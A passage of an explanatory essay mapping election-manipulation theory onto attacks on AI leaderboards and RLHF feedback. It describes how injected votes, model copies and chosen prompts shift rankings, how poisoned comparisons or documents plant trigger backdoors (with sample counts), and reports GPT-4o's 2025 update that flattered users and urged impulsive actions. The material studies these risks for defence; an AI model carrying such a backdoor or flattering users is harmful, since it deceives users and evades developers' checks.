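The third row shows most clearly that a model can rise without appearing in any of the new comparisons. Min and colleagues write that a few hundred votes can improve a model's ranking, but these larger gains took 20,000. They also tested a filter that discarded a vote if the model it favoured had less than a 30% chance of winning under the existing scores. Even with the filter, the attacks that used every pair raised the model six or seven places.

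The Borda count has the same weakness, because voters can hurt a strong rival by ranking weaker candidates above it. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) used the link between Bradley-Terry scores and the Borda count to predict that leaderboards would be vulnerable to added votes and inserted models. They also predicted that attackers could gain by choosing the prompts, and they tested all three attacks on about 100,000 public LMArena votes covering 55 models.

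| Attack | Limit | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Add votes, refitting the scores before each vote | 10,000 votes | 20 places |
| Add votes by a simple rule, without refitting | 10,000 votes | 15 places |
| Choose prompts | 10,000 prompts | 15 places |
| Insert copies of a model | 10 copies | 15 places |
| Insert copies and choose prompts | both limits | 45 places |

Most models gained less than these best cases. Still, adding votes could raise 23 of the 55 models by more than ten places, and every model below second place by at least one. The simple rule was less effective overall than the slower method but better near the top, where it brought 15 models into the top five, compared with eight.

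The attacker must also recognise the anonymous models. In a separate test, Fleisig and colleagues identified most open-weight models with more than 80% precision. Precision for proprietary models was about 40% to 50%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

They also varied the dataset from a quarter to twice its original size, repeating votes to make the larger versions. Manipulating the same share of votes produced about the same gain each time, so the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the dataset, as in the length example. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, and 10% of that would be over 500,000.

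### Adding models and near-duplicate responses

Adding a candidate can change the Borda winner even if nobody changes their opinion of the others. Suppose the ten raters also judge a response D, a slightly worse version of A, and all of them rank it directly below A. A gains a point from every rater, while B gains a point only from the four who already preferred B to A. A now has 22 points, B 17, D 12 and C 9, so A overtakes B.

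Fleisig and colleagues allowed the inserted copies to be of any model, including one unrelated to the target, and assumed that each copy would win and lose against the same opponents as the original. The best result moved a model from 19th to 4th place, but most gains were between one and seven places. Finding the best model to copy was easy because there were only 55 options. Finding both the best model to copy and the best prompt language for every target took less than five minutes on one processor.

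Unlike adding votes, this attack does not need to grow with the dataset, because the attacker submits a few models and the leaderboard's users supply the votes. When Fleisig and colleagues enlarged the dataset and gave each copy proportionally more votes, ten copies became slightly more effective.

In RLHF, near-duplicates can appear without an attacker, because a language model often writes similar responses to the same prompt. Suppose the 23 raters in the first example also judge a near-copy of C and consider the two equally good. Before the copy was added, C led B by 25 Borda points to 24. Thirteen raters prefer B to the copy, so B gains 13 points, while C ties with the copy and gains 11.5. B now wins by 37 to 36.5. Adding the copy has the same effect as comparing B with C more often, so adding candidates can change the winner in the same way as choosing which pairs raters compare.

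In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) defined a training method as safe from this if adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned scores by as little as we like. They proved that the standard method of fitting a reward model, with a penalty on large scores, fails this test even if the data perfectly represent the raters' preferences.

They also tested it with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and played three kinds of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance scored highest on average at first, but descriptions about art scored highest after the researchers added near-duplicates to the data. Both datasets were large, so random variation was unlikely to explain the change.

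Procaccia and colleagues' solution weights each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its near-copy then split roughly the weight the original had alone. In one of their examples, a response had a weight of 0.375, and after they added a near-copy, the two had a combined weight of 0.42. They proved that this method passes their test, and the scores in the Paris experiment barely changed when they used it. The method still ranks responses by their average win rate, as the Borda count does, but wins over near-copies count for less.

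The developer has to choose how to measure the distance between responses and what counts as a possible response. The proof also assumes many comparisons of every pair, but in practice each response may appear only once. Procaccia and colleagues built the Paris case to show the problem, and note that ordinary answers to the same prompt might not divide so sharply by topic. We can't use the Paris case to estimate how often near-duplicates distort a real reward model.

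### Separating Borda's weakness from luck

Copies can also help for reasons unrelated to the Borda count. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) studied companies that submit several copies of their own model in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. They assumed that all voters share the same preferences and behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts. Copies would then not change the order of the other models if votes were unlimited, but with limited votes each copy gets its own random set of results, and the company benefits from the luckiest copy.

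Suppose ten companies each enter one model, and the models are equally good. Each company has a 10% chance of coming first, but if one enters five copies of its model, its chance rises to 36%. In simulations based on Arena's published scores from January 2026, some models rose seven or more places after their companies added one copy. Arena's scores are very close together. When Hays and colleagues wrote the paper, the top model beat the 20th in only 58% of votes, so a little luck could move a model past many rivals.

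This makes the 15-place gain from inserted models harder to interpret. Fleisig and colleagues gave each copy the same results as the original, including any that were due to chance. If the copied model had by chance done unusually badly against the target, ten copies would have repeated that result ten times.

Their data on existing models give a better test. When they removed each family of models from the leaderboard, the remaining models could move one to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of random votes explained some of these changes but not all. For 38% of models, the presence or absence of a single other model had a larger effect than random removals did. Irrelevant candidates therefore affect the ranking, as predicted, but these experiments do not show how much of the 15-place gain comes from the voting rule.

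Fleisig and colleagues also borrowed a defence from real elections. Kiribati has used the Borda count for some of its elections, and political scientists have documented candidates being put forward there for strategic reasons. The same tactics seem to work much less well in Nauru, which uses a version that gives one point for first place, half a point for second and a third of a point for third. The researchers adapted this idea by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models.

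Mixing the two systems cut the largest gain from inserted copies from 15 places to eight, but slightly raised the average of each model's best gain, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. Using the new weights alone raised the average to 4.39. The defence only partly carries over to leaderboards, perhaps because Nauru's rule uses each voter's complete ranking. Leaderboard users judge only a few pairs, so Fleisig and colleagues had to base the weights on one overall ranking of the models.

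To defend against lucky scores, Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model receive a higher score than one its company ranked above it. A company with two identical models then has to guess which will be luckier, so the second copy gives it almost no advantage. Companies may still have reasons to misreport their rankings, for example if a weaker model could win in a separate category for open-weight models.

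### Choosing the prompts

An attacker can also raise a model's rank by entering prompts that suit it and voting honestly. Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added votes on prompts in that language. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place with prompts in Hungarian, and another from 38th to 23rd with prompts in Croatian. Some models changed rank after only 500 additional prompts. When they grouped prompts by features such as creativity or mathematics, the largest gain was 14 places, so checking only for unusual languages would miss many of these attacks.

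These figures may be too high. The added votes were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 votes to qualify, so a model's best language may have been one where it did well by chance. Consistent with this, models tended to gain more when their best language had fewer votes. New votes in the same language would probably help them less than the copies did.

In this attack, the attacker changes the question but not the models or anyone's preferences. The standard list of control problems has no counterpart, because all voters in an election answer the same question and the chair can change only who votes, who runs and how they are grouped. On a leaderboard, each prompt is a different question, and the same person may honestly prefer one model's answers in Hungarian and another's in English.

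Among the control problems, adding voters is the closest match. If we treat each prompt as a voter who ranks the models by their answers, the attacker is adding voters who are likely to favor the target model. But in the control problem, the possible voters are a fixed list, and the chair knows how each would vote. The supply of possible prompts is unlimited, and the attacker knows only that the target usually does well on a certain kind. The match is even worse if the candidates are responses to a single prompt, as in the best translation of elections to RLHF, because a new prompt brings new candidates and starts a separate election.

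The attack works partly because the Borda count averages over all votes, so a large group of similar prompts can dominate the average. The same risk exists in training when raters write their own prompts. Procaccia and colleagues mention that Anthropic has let raters discuss any topic they liked with its models. A group of raters could then influence which topics the reward model fits best, even if none of their labels were false.

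### Deleting votes

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how few votes someone would have to remove from a leaderboard to change which model comes first. This is destructive control by deleting voters, treating each vote as a separate voter. Even without an attacker, that number measures how much the ranking depends on a few votes.

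Trying every possible set of votes would take far too long, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores. On about 50,000 votes, this took less than three minutes on a laptop. The refit confirms that each change is real, but the method may miss a smaller set that would also work, so the true minimums may be lower than the numbers in the table.

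| Data | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

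Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more stable because it uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges. It also includes only six models, which may leave larger gaps between them. Close contests outside AI can also be fragile. Removing 17 of 109,892 professional basketball games from the results was enough to change which team ranked first.

The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were both losses by one version of GPT-4 to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Another version of GPT-4 was almost level with it, so removing these losses changed the leader. If every pair of models appears equally often, a loss lowers a model's Borda count by one point whoever the opponent is. The Bradley-Terry fit instead gives surprising labels more weight, as it does in a reward model, so the most useful votes to delete are often the most surprising ones. A loss to an equal opponent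 has a weight of 0.5, while a loss to an opponent that the model should beat 95% of the time has a weight of 0.95.

A change of leader matters much less in training than on a leaderboard. Suppose two responses differ in score by 0.001 and a few deletions reverse that difference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds between them in the trained policy change by only about 2%, which users would be unlikely to notice.

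## When the outcome is a learned function and not a winner

The exact match between feedback attacks and election attacks applies to a single prompt with a fixed list of responses. But the trained policy also answers prompts that nobody rated, most of which users haven't written yet.

### How a false label reaches an unrated prompt

Suppose a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of two features, how certain it sounds (0 to 2) and whether it includes practical detail (0 or 1), with the weights learned in training. Raters have judged three responses to a prompt about keeping bread fresh, but nobody has rated the two responses to a prompt about combining medicines.

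| Prompt | Response | Certainty | Detail | Honest score | Score after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread (rated) | A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bread (rated) | B | 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Bread (rated) | C | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Medicines (unrated) | D | 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Medicines (unrated) | E | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 |

Six of ten raters preferred B to A, and eight of ten preferred C to A. The best fit gives certainty a weight of $\log(6/4) \approx 0.41$ and detail a weight of $\log(8/2) \approx 1.39$. On the medicines prompt, the detailed response E therefore scores higher than the very certain response D, although neither has received a vote.

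Now an attacker flips one label, so that seven raters prefer B to A. The ranking on the bread prompt is still C, B, A, but D overtakes E. With $\beta = 0.1$, training on the honest labels multiplies the ratio of E's probability to D's by about 315, compared with the reference policy. After the flip, training instead multiplies the ratio of D's probability to E's by about 22. Anyone who treated the bread prompt as an election would see the same ranking both times and conclude that the attack had failed.

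Kusaka and colleagues state the general condition behind this example. Suppose the feature differences in the dataset can be combined to give the difference between any two responses to any prompt. Then two reward functions that agree on every comparison in the data agree everywhere, apart from an amount that depends only on the prompt. The condition normally holds when there are more comparisons than features. The 20 labels about bread then determine the ranking for every prompt whose responses differ only in certainty and detail. The attacker also can't change the gap between D and E without changing the score of B or C.

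Training a whole neural network also changes the features, so researchers have to run experiments to find out how far a false label's effect will spread.

### Attacks that appear only under a trigger

An attacker may want the model to misbehave only in rare conditions. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular word. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a rater who plants one through feedback. The rater writes some of the prompts, adds the trigger to them, and labels the more harmful response as better. The rater wants a model that complies with any harmful request containing the trigger and stays safe on everything else.

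They simulated this on about 42,500 comparisons from the part of HH-RLHF in which raters judged harmlessness, using LLaMA-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often the reward model gave the safer response the higher score.

| Comparisons poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, ordinary prompts | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
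| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

About 212 poisoned comparisons were enough to make the reward model prefer the harmful response more often than not when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed, so a normal evaluation would not have revealed the problem. Complexity theory studies how hard it is to choose well, but here poisoning the examples with the largest gap in harmfulness worked only slightly better overall than poisoning random ones.

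The policy was much harder to corrupt. On 224 test prompts, the backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, though 3% was enough if they trained for two passes over the data or confined the attack to one harmful topic. The attacker can't label what the policy writes during reinforcement learning, because the reward model does that. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates false labels because honest raters disagree so often. Their attack relied on the developer using the same prompts in both phases and not checking the labels.

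A small calculation shows why a trigger can make a few labels go a long way. Let $w$ be the reward model's weight on harmlessness for all prompts, and let $v$ be an extra weight that counts only when the trigger is present. A large number of honest comparisons hold $w$ in place. The attacker adds $k$ comparisons with the trigger, each preferring a response that is one unit less harmless, and the loss includes a penalty of $\lambda v^2/2$. At the minimum of the loss,

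$$k\,\sigma(w+v) = -\lambda v$$

With the trigger present, the harmful response scores higher than the safe one when $w+v$ falls below zero, which happens once $k$ exceeds $2\lambda w$. With $w=1$ and $\lambda=10$, the attacker needs 21 comparisons, whether the developer has ten thousand honest ones or ten million. Honest raters never use the trigger, so their comparisons don't counteract the attacker's effect on $v$. In the earlier attacks on length and on leaderboards, honest votes counteracted the injected ones, so the number of injected votes had to grow with the dataset.

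The result depends on the penalty staying the same size as the data grow. The reward model in this setup also starts with a feature for the trigger, which a real network has to learn.

### A share of the data or a number of examples

Rando and Tramèr kept their dataset at one size, so their result for the policy can be read as either 5% of the comparisons or about 2,100 of them. Later experiments on preference data also found backdoors feasible, but Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that these experiments usually reported a percentage. They separated the percentage from the count, though mainly in pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text before any rater is involved.

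The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The larger models generally trained on proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger. The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but never with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

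Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

In these experiments, the attacker wrote the text that the model learned to reproduce, whereas a rater in preference comparisons only chooses between responses. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives later safety training, and continued training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors. The 13-billion-parameter model was small even when they trained it, and Anthropic says in its own account of the work that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

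*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on feedback itself. The attacker is an ordinary user who can write prompts and vote responses up or down. The model writes every response, so the user can reward a false claim only if the model sometimes produces it. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them from the attacker. They used KTO, a training method that learns from single responses marked good or bad.

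In multiple-choice tests, the model's rate of choosing a false claim about an invented animal rose from 5% to 51–65%, depending on the version of the attack. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Here too the number of false votes mattered most. With 100 of them among 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Only the attacker votes on the invented animal, just as only the attacker uses the trigger. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the false votes all push in one direction, and that ordinary feedback does little to cancel them because it is about other things.

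The attack had a much smaller effect with DPO than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the two comparable. With DPO, they report an effect of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers.

### Drawing the line between won and lost

The hardness theorems rely on a yes-or-no outcome, which is whether a candidate wins. A learned policy can change a little or a lot, so a successful attack has to be defined by a threshold. Yang and colleagues set theirs as a tolerance around the target policy. The experiments use other thresholds, and the size of a successful attack depends on which one is used.

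Rando and Tramèr's attacker needed about 212 labels to make the reward model usually prefer the harmful response when the trigger was present, and about ten times as many to make the policy write harmful answers. A developer who estimated the margin of victory from the reward model alone would have concluded that the finished model was far easier to attack than it was.

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and gibberish scores very high. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the other three, so the attack succeeded on all four. If the threshold were 300, the attack on the smallest model would count as a failure at 250 documents, and the number of documents needed would appear to vary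 with model size. With 500 documents, all four models would exceed either threshold.

In Hillel and colleagues' work, the attack succeeded on multiple-choice questions but mostly failed on open-ended ones. A multiple-choice test is close to an election, since the model picks from two listed answers. When they asked about the invented animal or the financial news without listing answers, the model went back to what it had said before the attack, even with 2,000 poisoned examples. With 5,000 out of 10,000, it repeated the false claim in 16% of answers.

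### When the policy writes the next candidates

In online training, the developer alternates between collecting comparisons and updating the policy, so the policy from each round writes the responses compared in the next. The 23 raters from the first example put B first when the model mostly wrote C. If training continues until the model writes B 90% of the time and A and C 5% each, the same raters, with the same preferences, put A first, because nearly every comparison is against B and A beats B by 12 to 11.

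An attack on one round therefore also changes which responses raters see in the next. This may help the developer, because if false labels make a bad response more common, honest raters see it more often and can mark it down. Rando and Tramèr make a similar point about the broken text that some of their models produced, which raters would have penalised if training had continued in rounds. Honest raters don't correct a backdoor this way, because they don't write prompts with the trigger. Rando and Tramèr used a fixed dataset in their experiments, and they caution that the attack might behave differently with online collection.

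### Several referendums at once

Voting theory has models in which people decide many questions together. *On Complexity of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda* (Christian, Fellows and colleagues, 2007) defines a problem with a table of yes and no votes, in which each row is a voter and each column is a referendum. A lobby has a target result for every referendum and can rewrite the rows of at most $k$ voters. The problem is to decide whether the lobby can reach all its targets by majority vote.

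If rows are raters and each column is a prompt with two responses, lobbying in multiple referenda models rater corruption across many prompts. The lobby's targets can include results it wants to keep. *A Multivariate Complexity Analysis of Lobbying in Multiple Referenda* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with the votes of five faction leaders in the German parliament on four issues. A lobby that wants to reverse three of the results and keep the fourth has to win over two leaders. A backdoor has the same form because it changes the result on prompts with the trigger and keeps it on all others.

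Christian and colleagues proved that the problem is W[2]-complete, which is strong evidence that no method does much better than trying every group of $k$ voters, even when $k$ is small. They concluded that lobbying under direct democracy is "virtually impossible" for computational reasons. As with label flips, the problem turned out to be easier in practice than in the worst case, and Bredereck and colleagues solved it efficiently in tests on random and real votes. They found an algorithm that is fast when there are few referendums, and a greedy method that gives the best answer for up to four. The first algorithm would not help against a feedback dataset with thousands of prompts in place of referendums, because its running time grows extremely fast with their number.

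*The Complexity of Probabilistic Lobbying* (Binkele-Raible, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2009) introduces a model that replaces each voter's yes or no with a probability, which suits raters who would not always give the same label. The lobby pays to raise a voter's probability step by step. Winning under strict majority requires more than half of the voters to each have a probability above a threshold, while under average majority only the average probability has to exceed it.

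In their example, two voters face three referendums with a threshold of 50%:

| | Referendum 1 | Referendum 2 | Referendum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, before payment | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Voter 1, after receiving $75 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Voter 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Average after payment | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The payment is enough to win all three referendums under average majority but none under strict majority, because Voter 1 and Voter 2 are never both above 50%. Average majority is closer to what a reward model does, because the Borda theorem also uses average shares. The bribery model covers many prompts and degrees of success, with an explicit threshold.

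The complexity results resemble those for microbribery. If the lobby pays to change one voter's probability on one referendum, the problem is easy, because the lobby can find the cheapest way to win each referendum and add up the costs. If it pays a voter and the money is spread equally over all the referendums, the problem is NP-complete. The easy case relies on each referendum's column being separate from the others. The columns in the bread example are not separate, because a change in one decides another that contains no votes.

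### Questions linked by a rule

Judgment aggregation, a neighbouring branch of social choice theory, studies votes on questions that depend on one another. *Computational Aspects of Manipulation and Control in Judgment Aggregation* (Baumeister, Erdélyi and colleagues, 2013) illustrates it with three judges at a football match. A penalty is due if there was a foul and it took place in the penalty area.

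| | In the penalty area | Foul | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majorities contradict each other. The premise-based procedure avoids the contradiction by taking votes only on the first two questions and deriving the third, so the team gets its penalty. A briber who wants to prevent the penalty can pay Judge 1 to deny the foul. This changes the result on the third question although nobody voted on it, much as the flipped label about bread changed the ranking of answers about medicines. Bredereck and colleagues show that lobbying is the special case with premises but no conclusions.

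Links between questions can make bribery even harder to compute. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Manipulation and Bribery in Judgment Aggregation* (2024) places bribery, under several rules, in a class that researchers believe lies beyond NP. In this class, even checking whether a proposed bribe works can be intractable. The paper also gives practical algorithms that repeatedly call a standard solver.

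Yet judgment aggregation with majority votes would miss the attack in the bread example because it ignores the size of each majority. The premises "B beats A" and "C beats A" are true both before and after the flip, so any conclusion derived from them stays the same. The ranking of D and E changed because B's majority grew from six to seven. Probabilistic lobbying keeps the size of each majority, but it doesn't link the questions as judgment aggregation does. A model with both features could describe the example exactly, with D beating E when twice the log-odds of B over A exceed the log-odds of C over A. With many features, that condition becomes the system of equations that Yang and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues already use for label flips.

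Even this combined model needs someone to specify the links before the vote, whereas a language model learns them in training. Rando and Tramèr found that supervised fine-tuning alone on their poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on unseen prompts and topics, but the full RLHF process did. Souly and colleagues later used supervised fine-tuning on a different model, and their backdoor carried over to test questions. In Hillel and colleagues' experiments, 200 poisoned examples were enough to make the model write insecure code in 60% of open-ended tasks, while 2,000 did not make it repeat a false claim in open answers. They suggest that strengthening a habit the model already has is easier than overriding what it knows.

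How far a false label spreads thus depends on the training method and on what the model learned before anyone voted, neither of which is recorded in the votes. The organiser of a set of referendums could check the result of each one, but the developer cannot check the model's response to every prompt, because nobody can list all the prompts that might contain a trigger.

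## Raters who are recruited, filtered and replaced

The standard election model starts from a fixed list of voters, and a chair who alters that list is cheating. AI developers have to create their own list of raters, and they hire raters, test them, drop some and change suppliers while the comparisons are still coming in. Voting theorists call many of these actions control, although developers usually have good reasons for them.

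### How developers choose who votes

To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. According to OpenAI's 2022 paper, applicants took a screening test that measured, among other things, how often they agreed with OpenAI's researchers about which texts were sensitive and which responses were better.

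Suppliers now work on a much larger scale. Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models, says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and Scale AI claims to have more than 700,000 graduates, according to a magazine feature that beSpacific quotes. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes lawyers, doctors and people with PhDs grading models' answers.

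These pools can change quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale AI, days after Meta invested billions of dollars in the company and hired its founder (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, citing Wired, reports that Google laid off more than 200 people who had worked on its AI products.

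Several ordinary decisions about raters have a counterpart among the control problems:

| What the developer does | Usual reason | Nearest control problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hires doctors to rate medical answers | Expertise | Adding voters |
| Removes raters who fail a test | Accuracy | Deleting voters |
| Ends a contract with a supplier | Cost, security or competition | Deleting a block of voters |
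| Sends each topic to a separate team | Expertise | Partitioning voters, but without a final |
| Starts counting users' ratings | More data | Adding voters |
| Drops items on which raters disagree | Less noise | None, since this cancels a whole election |

Screening raters by agreement can decide the result directly through the choice of test question, perhaps without anybody noticing. In the earlier example, five of the ten raters rank the responses ABC, four BCA and one ACB, and B wins the Borda count by 13 points to A's 12. If the developer's researchers prefer A to B and use that pair as the test question, the four BCA raters fail and A wins by 12 points to B's 5. If the test question is about B and C instead, and the researchers prefer B, only the ACB rater fails and B wins by 13 points to A's 10.

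Checking whether raters agree with themselves avoids this problem but needs many labels from each rater. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that in the most widely used feedback datasets, the same person rarely rates the same response twice. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, and estimate that a reliable score takes at least 15 to 20 repeats. At 5%, a rater would have to give 300 to 400 labels to reach that number. The check therefore works best for the raters who give the most labels, who also have the most influence on the reward model. It hardly works for someone who rates for only an afternoon.

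### When a filter changes the majority

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested what happens when a developer removes inconsistent raters. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that person had rated. They counted a rater as inconsistent if the variation within themes was almost as large as the variation within random groups.

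The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated small teams by repeatedly drawing five raters for each prompt and taking a majority vote on whether it was harmful, using a rating of 50 as the threshold. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgement on 18.6% of prompts.

That figure may overstate the effect of the filter. The detailed results list 17 reversals when only consistent raters vote and 11 when only inconsistent raters vote. The total, 28, is 18.7% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. If that figure combines the two, removing the inconsistent raters reversed about 11% of the judgements. In their work on leaderboards, Fleisig and colleagues compared each removal with a random removal of the same size. The same comparison here would show how many reversals come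 from the filter and how many come from chance in drawing five people.

The measure of inconsistency is also open to question, because a rater who considers some prompts about self-harm dangerous and others harmless will have a wide spread of ratings within that theme, even if each rating is careful and stable. The paper has more direct evidence from another dataset, where one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

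We can't use voting theory to decide which of these raters a developer may remove, because any deletion counts as control, whatever the motive. One way to separate quality control from rigging is to ask whether the developer would still remove the rater if their opinions were reversed. The person who gave the greeting three different scores would be removed either way. A rater who fails an agreement test would pass it with the opposite opinions, so the test selects for opinions.

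The inconsistency filter passes this test but still shifts the result. If a rater changed every score $x$ to $100-x$, the spread of their scores would stay the same, and so would the decision to keep or remove them. But in PluriHarms the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65, so the filter mostly removed lenient raters. A developer therefore needs to compare the results with and without the filter, even if its criterion is neutral.

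The comparison still doesn't show which result is right. Consistent raters may notice dangers that others miss, or they may judge everything on a given theme the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues don't establish whether this kind of filtering improves reward models. They found no clear division between good and bad raters, and personal characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a developer could not solve the problem by hiring different people.

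### Users as an open electorate

ChatGPT's users can give a response a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Nobody recruits or screens these raters, and they choose what to rate. In April 2025, OpenAI used their ratings as an additional reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.

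In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that users sometimes favour agreeable responses and that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Two methods of election control can similarly succeed together when each would fail alone. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

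In election terms, the company had added a large group of voters and decided how much they would count. It described no attack and no false ratings. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while users' ratings put the flattering answer three points ahead. If the ratings have 20% of the weight, the honest answer leads by 0.2 points. If they have 30%, it trails by 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving from 20% to 30% without changing any ratings multiplies the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by about 55.

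OpenAI had tested the update before release, partly on a small group of users from the same electorate, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction, a decision it later called wrong. Asking users what they like is unlikely to reveal that a model pleases them too much.

An open pool also lets in attackers. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, one user taught a small model false news by voting, without having to sign a contract or pass an identity check.

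### Traded accounts, spam and raters who use AI

Companies check the identity of paid raters, but some people get around the checks. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* investigated a black market in accounts for Outlier, a rating platform owned by Scale AI, and similar services. Pay depends on the country, so someone in Kenya can earn more by working through an account registered in Canada. The registered owner and the actual worker split the money.

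*AI training is booming*, a summary of a Business Insider investigation, counts at least 100 Facebook groups offering real or fake accounts. Most of the evidence about the size of this market comes from the traders. One told the reporters that he obtained ten false accounts a day, and another said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his. The reporters paid a seller $100 and received nothing, so some of the trade is fraud. Two workers showed them images of Canadian and Italian accounts that they said they had used. Outlier replied that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but it did not directly answer whether the registered person always does the work.

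The account traders AlgorithmWatch interviewed wanted wages, and none mentioned trying to influence a model. Their trade still undermines screening, because the person who passed the test may not be the one giving the labels. Extra accounts add no influence by themselves, but they can help one person get more work or keep working after a suspension. *The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some labelers hold several accounts for these reasons. If a developer trusts labels on which several raters agree, labels from one person's accounts can look like independent confirmation.

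Genuine accounts can also produce worthless labels. Futurism reports that, according to internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc, contractors flooded a Scale AI programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The programme was supposed to have experts train Google's systems. The spam included gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning generated by GPT models, and many of the contractors reportedly still got paid. A supplier may catch spam before delivery, so the allegation does not show how much of it Google used in training.

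Removing bad raters leads to mistakes too. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, citing Business Insider, reports that Scale AI kept lists of contractors marked "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and that it had banned some contractors by mistake. The same investigation found project files that anyone with the link could open, including some that they could edit. An outsider who can edit raters' instructions has some of the powers of an election chair.

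In September 2026, 404 Media reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) that several contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Its sources included three contractors, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… slop to it*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026) reports that the project's internal rules ban ChatGPT, the writing assistant Grammarly and AI detectors. OpenAI or its suppliers caught some of the raters who used AI, but the dismissals don't show how many they missed.

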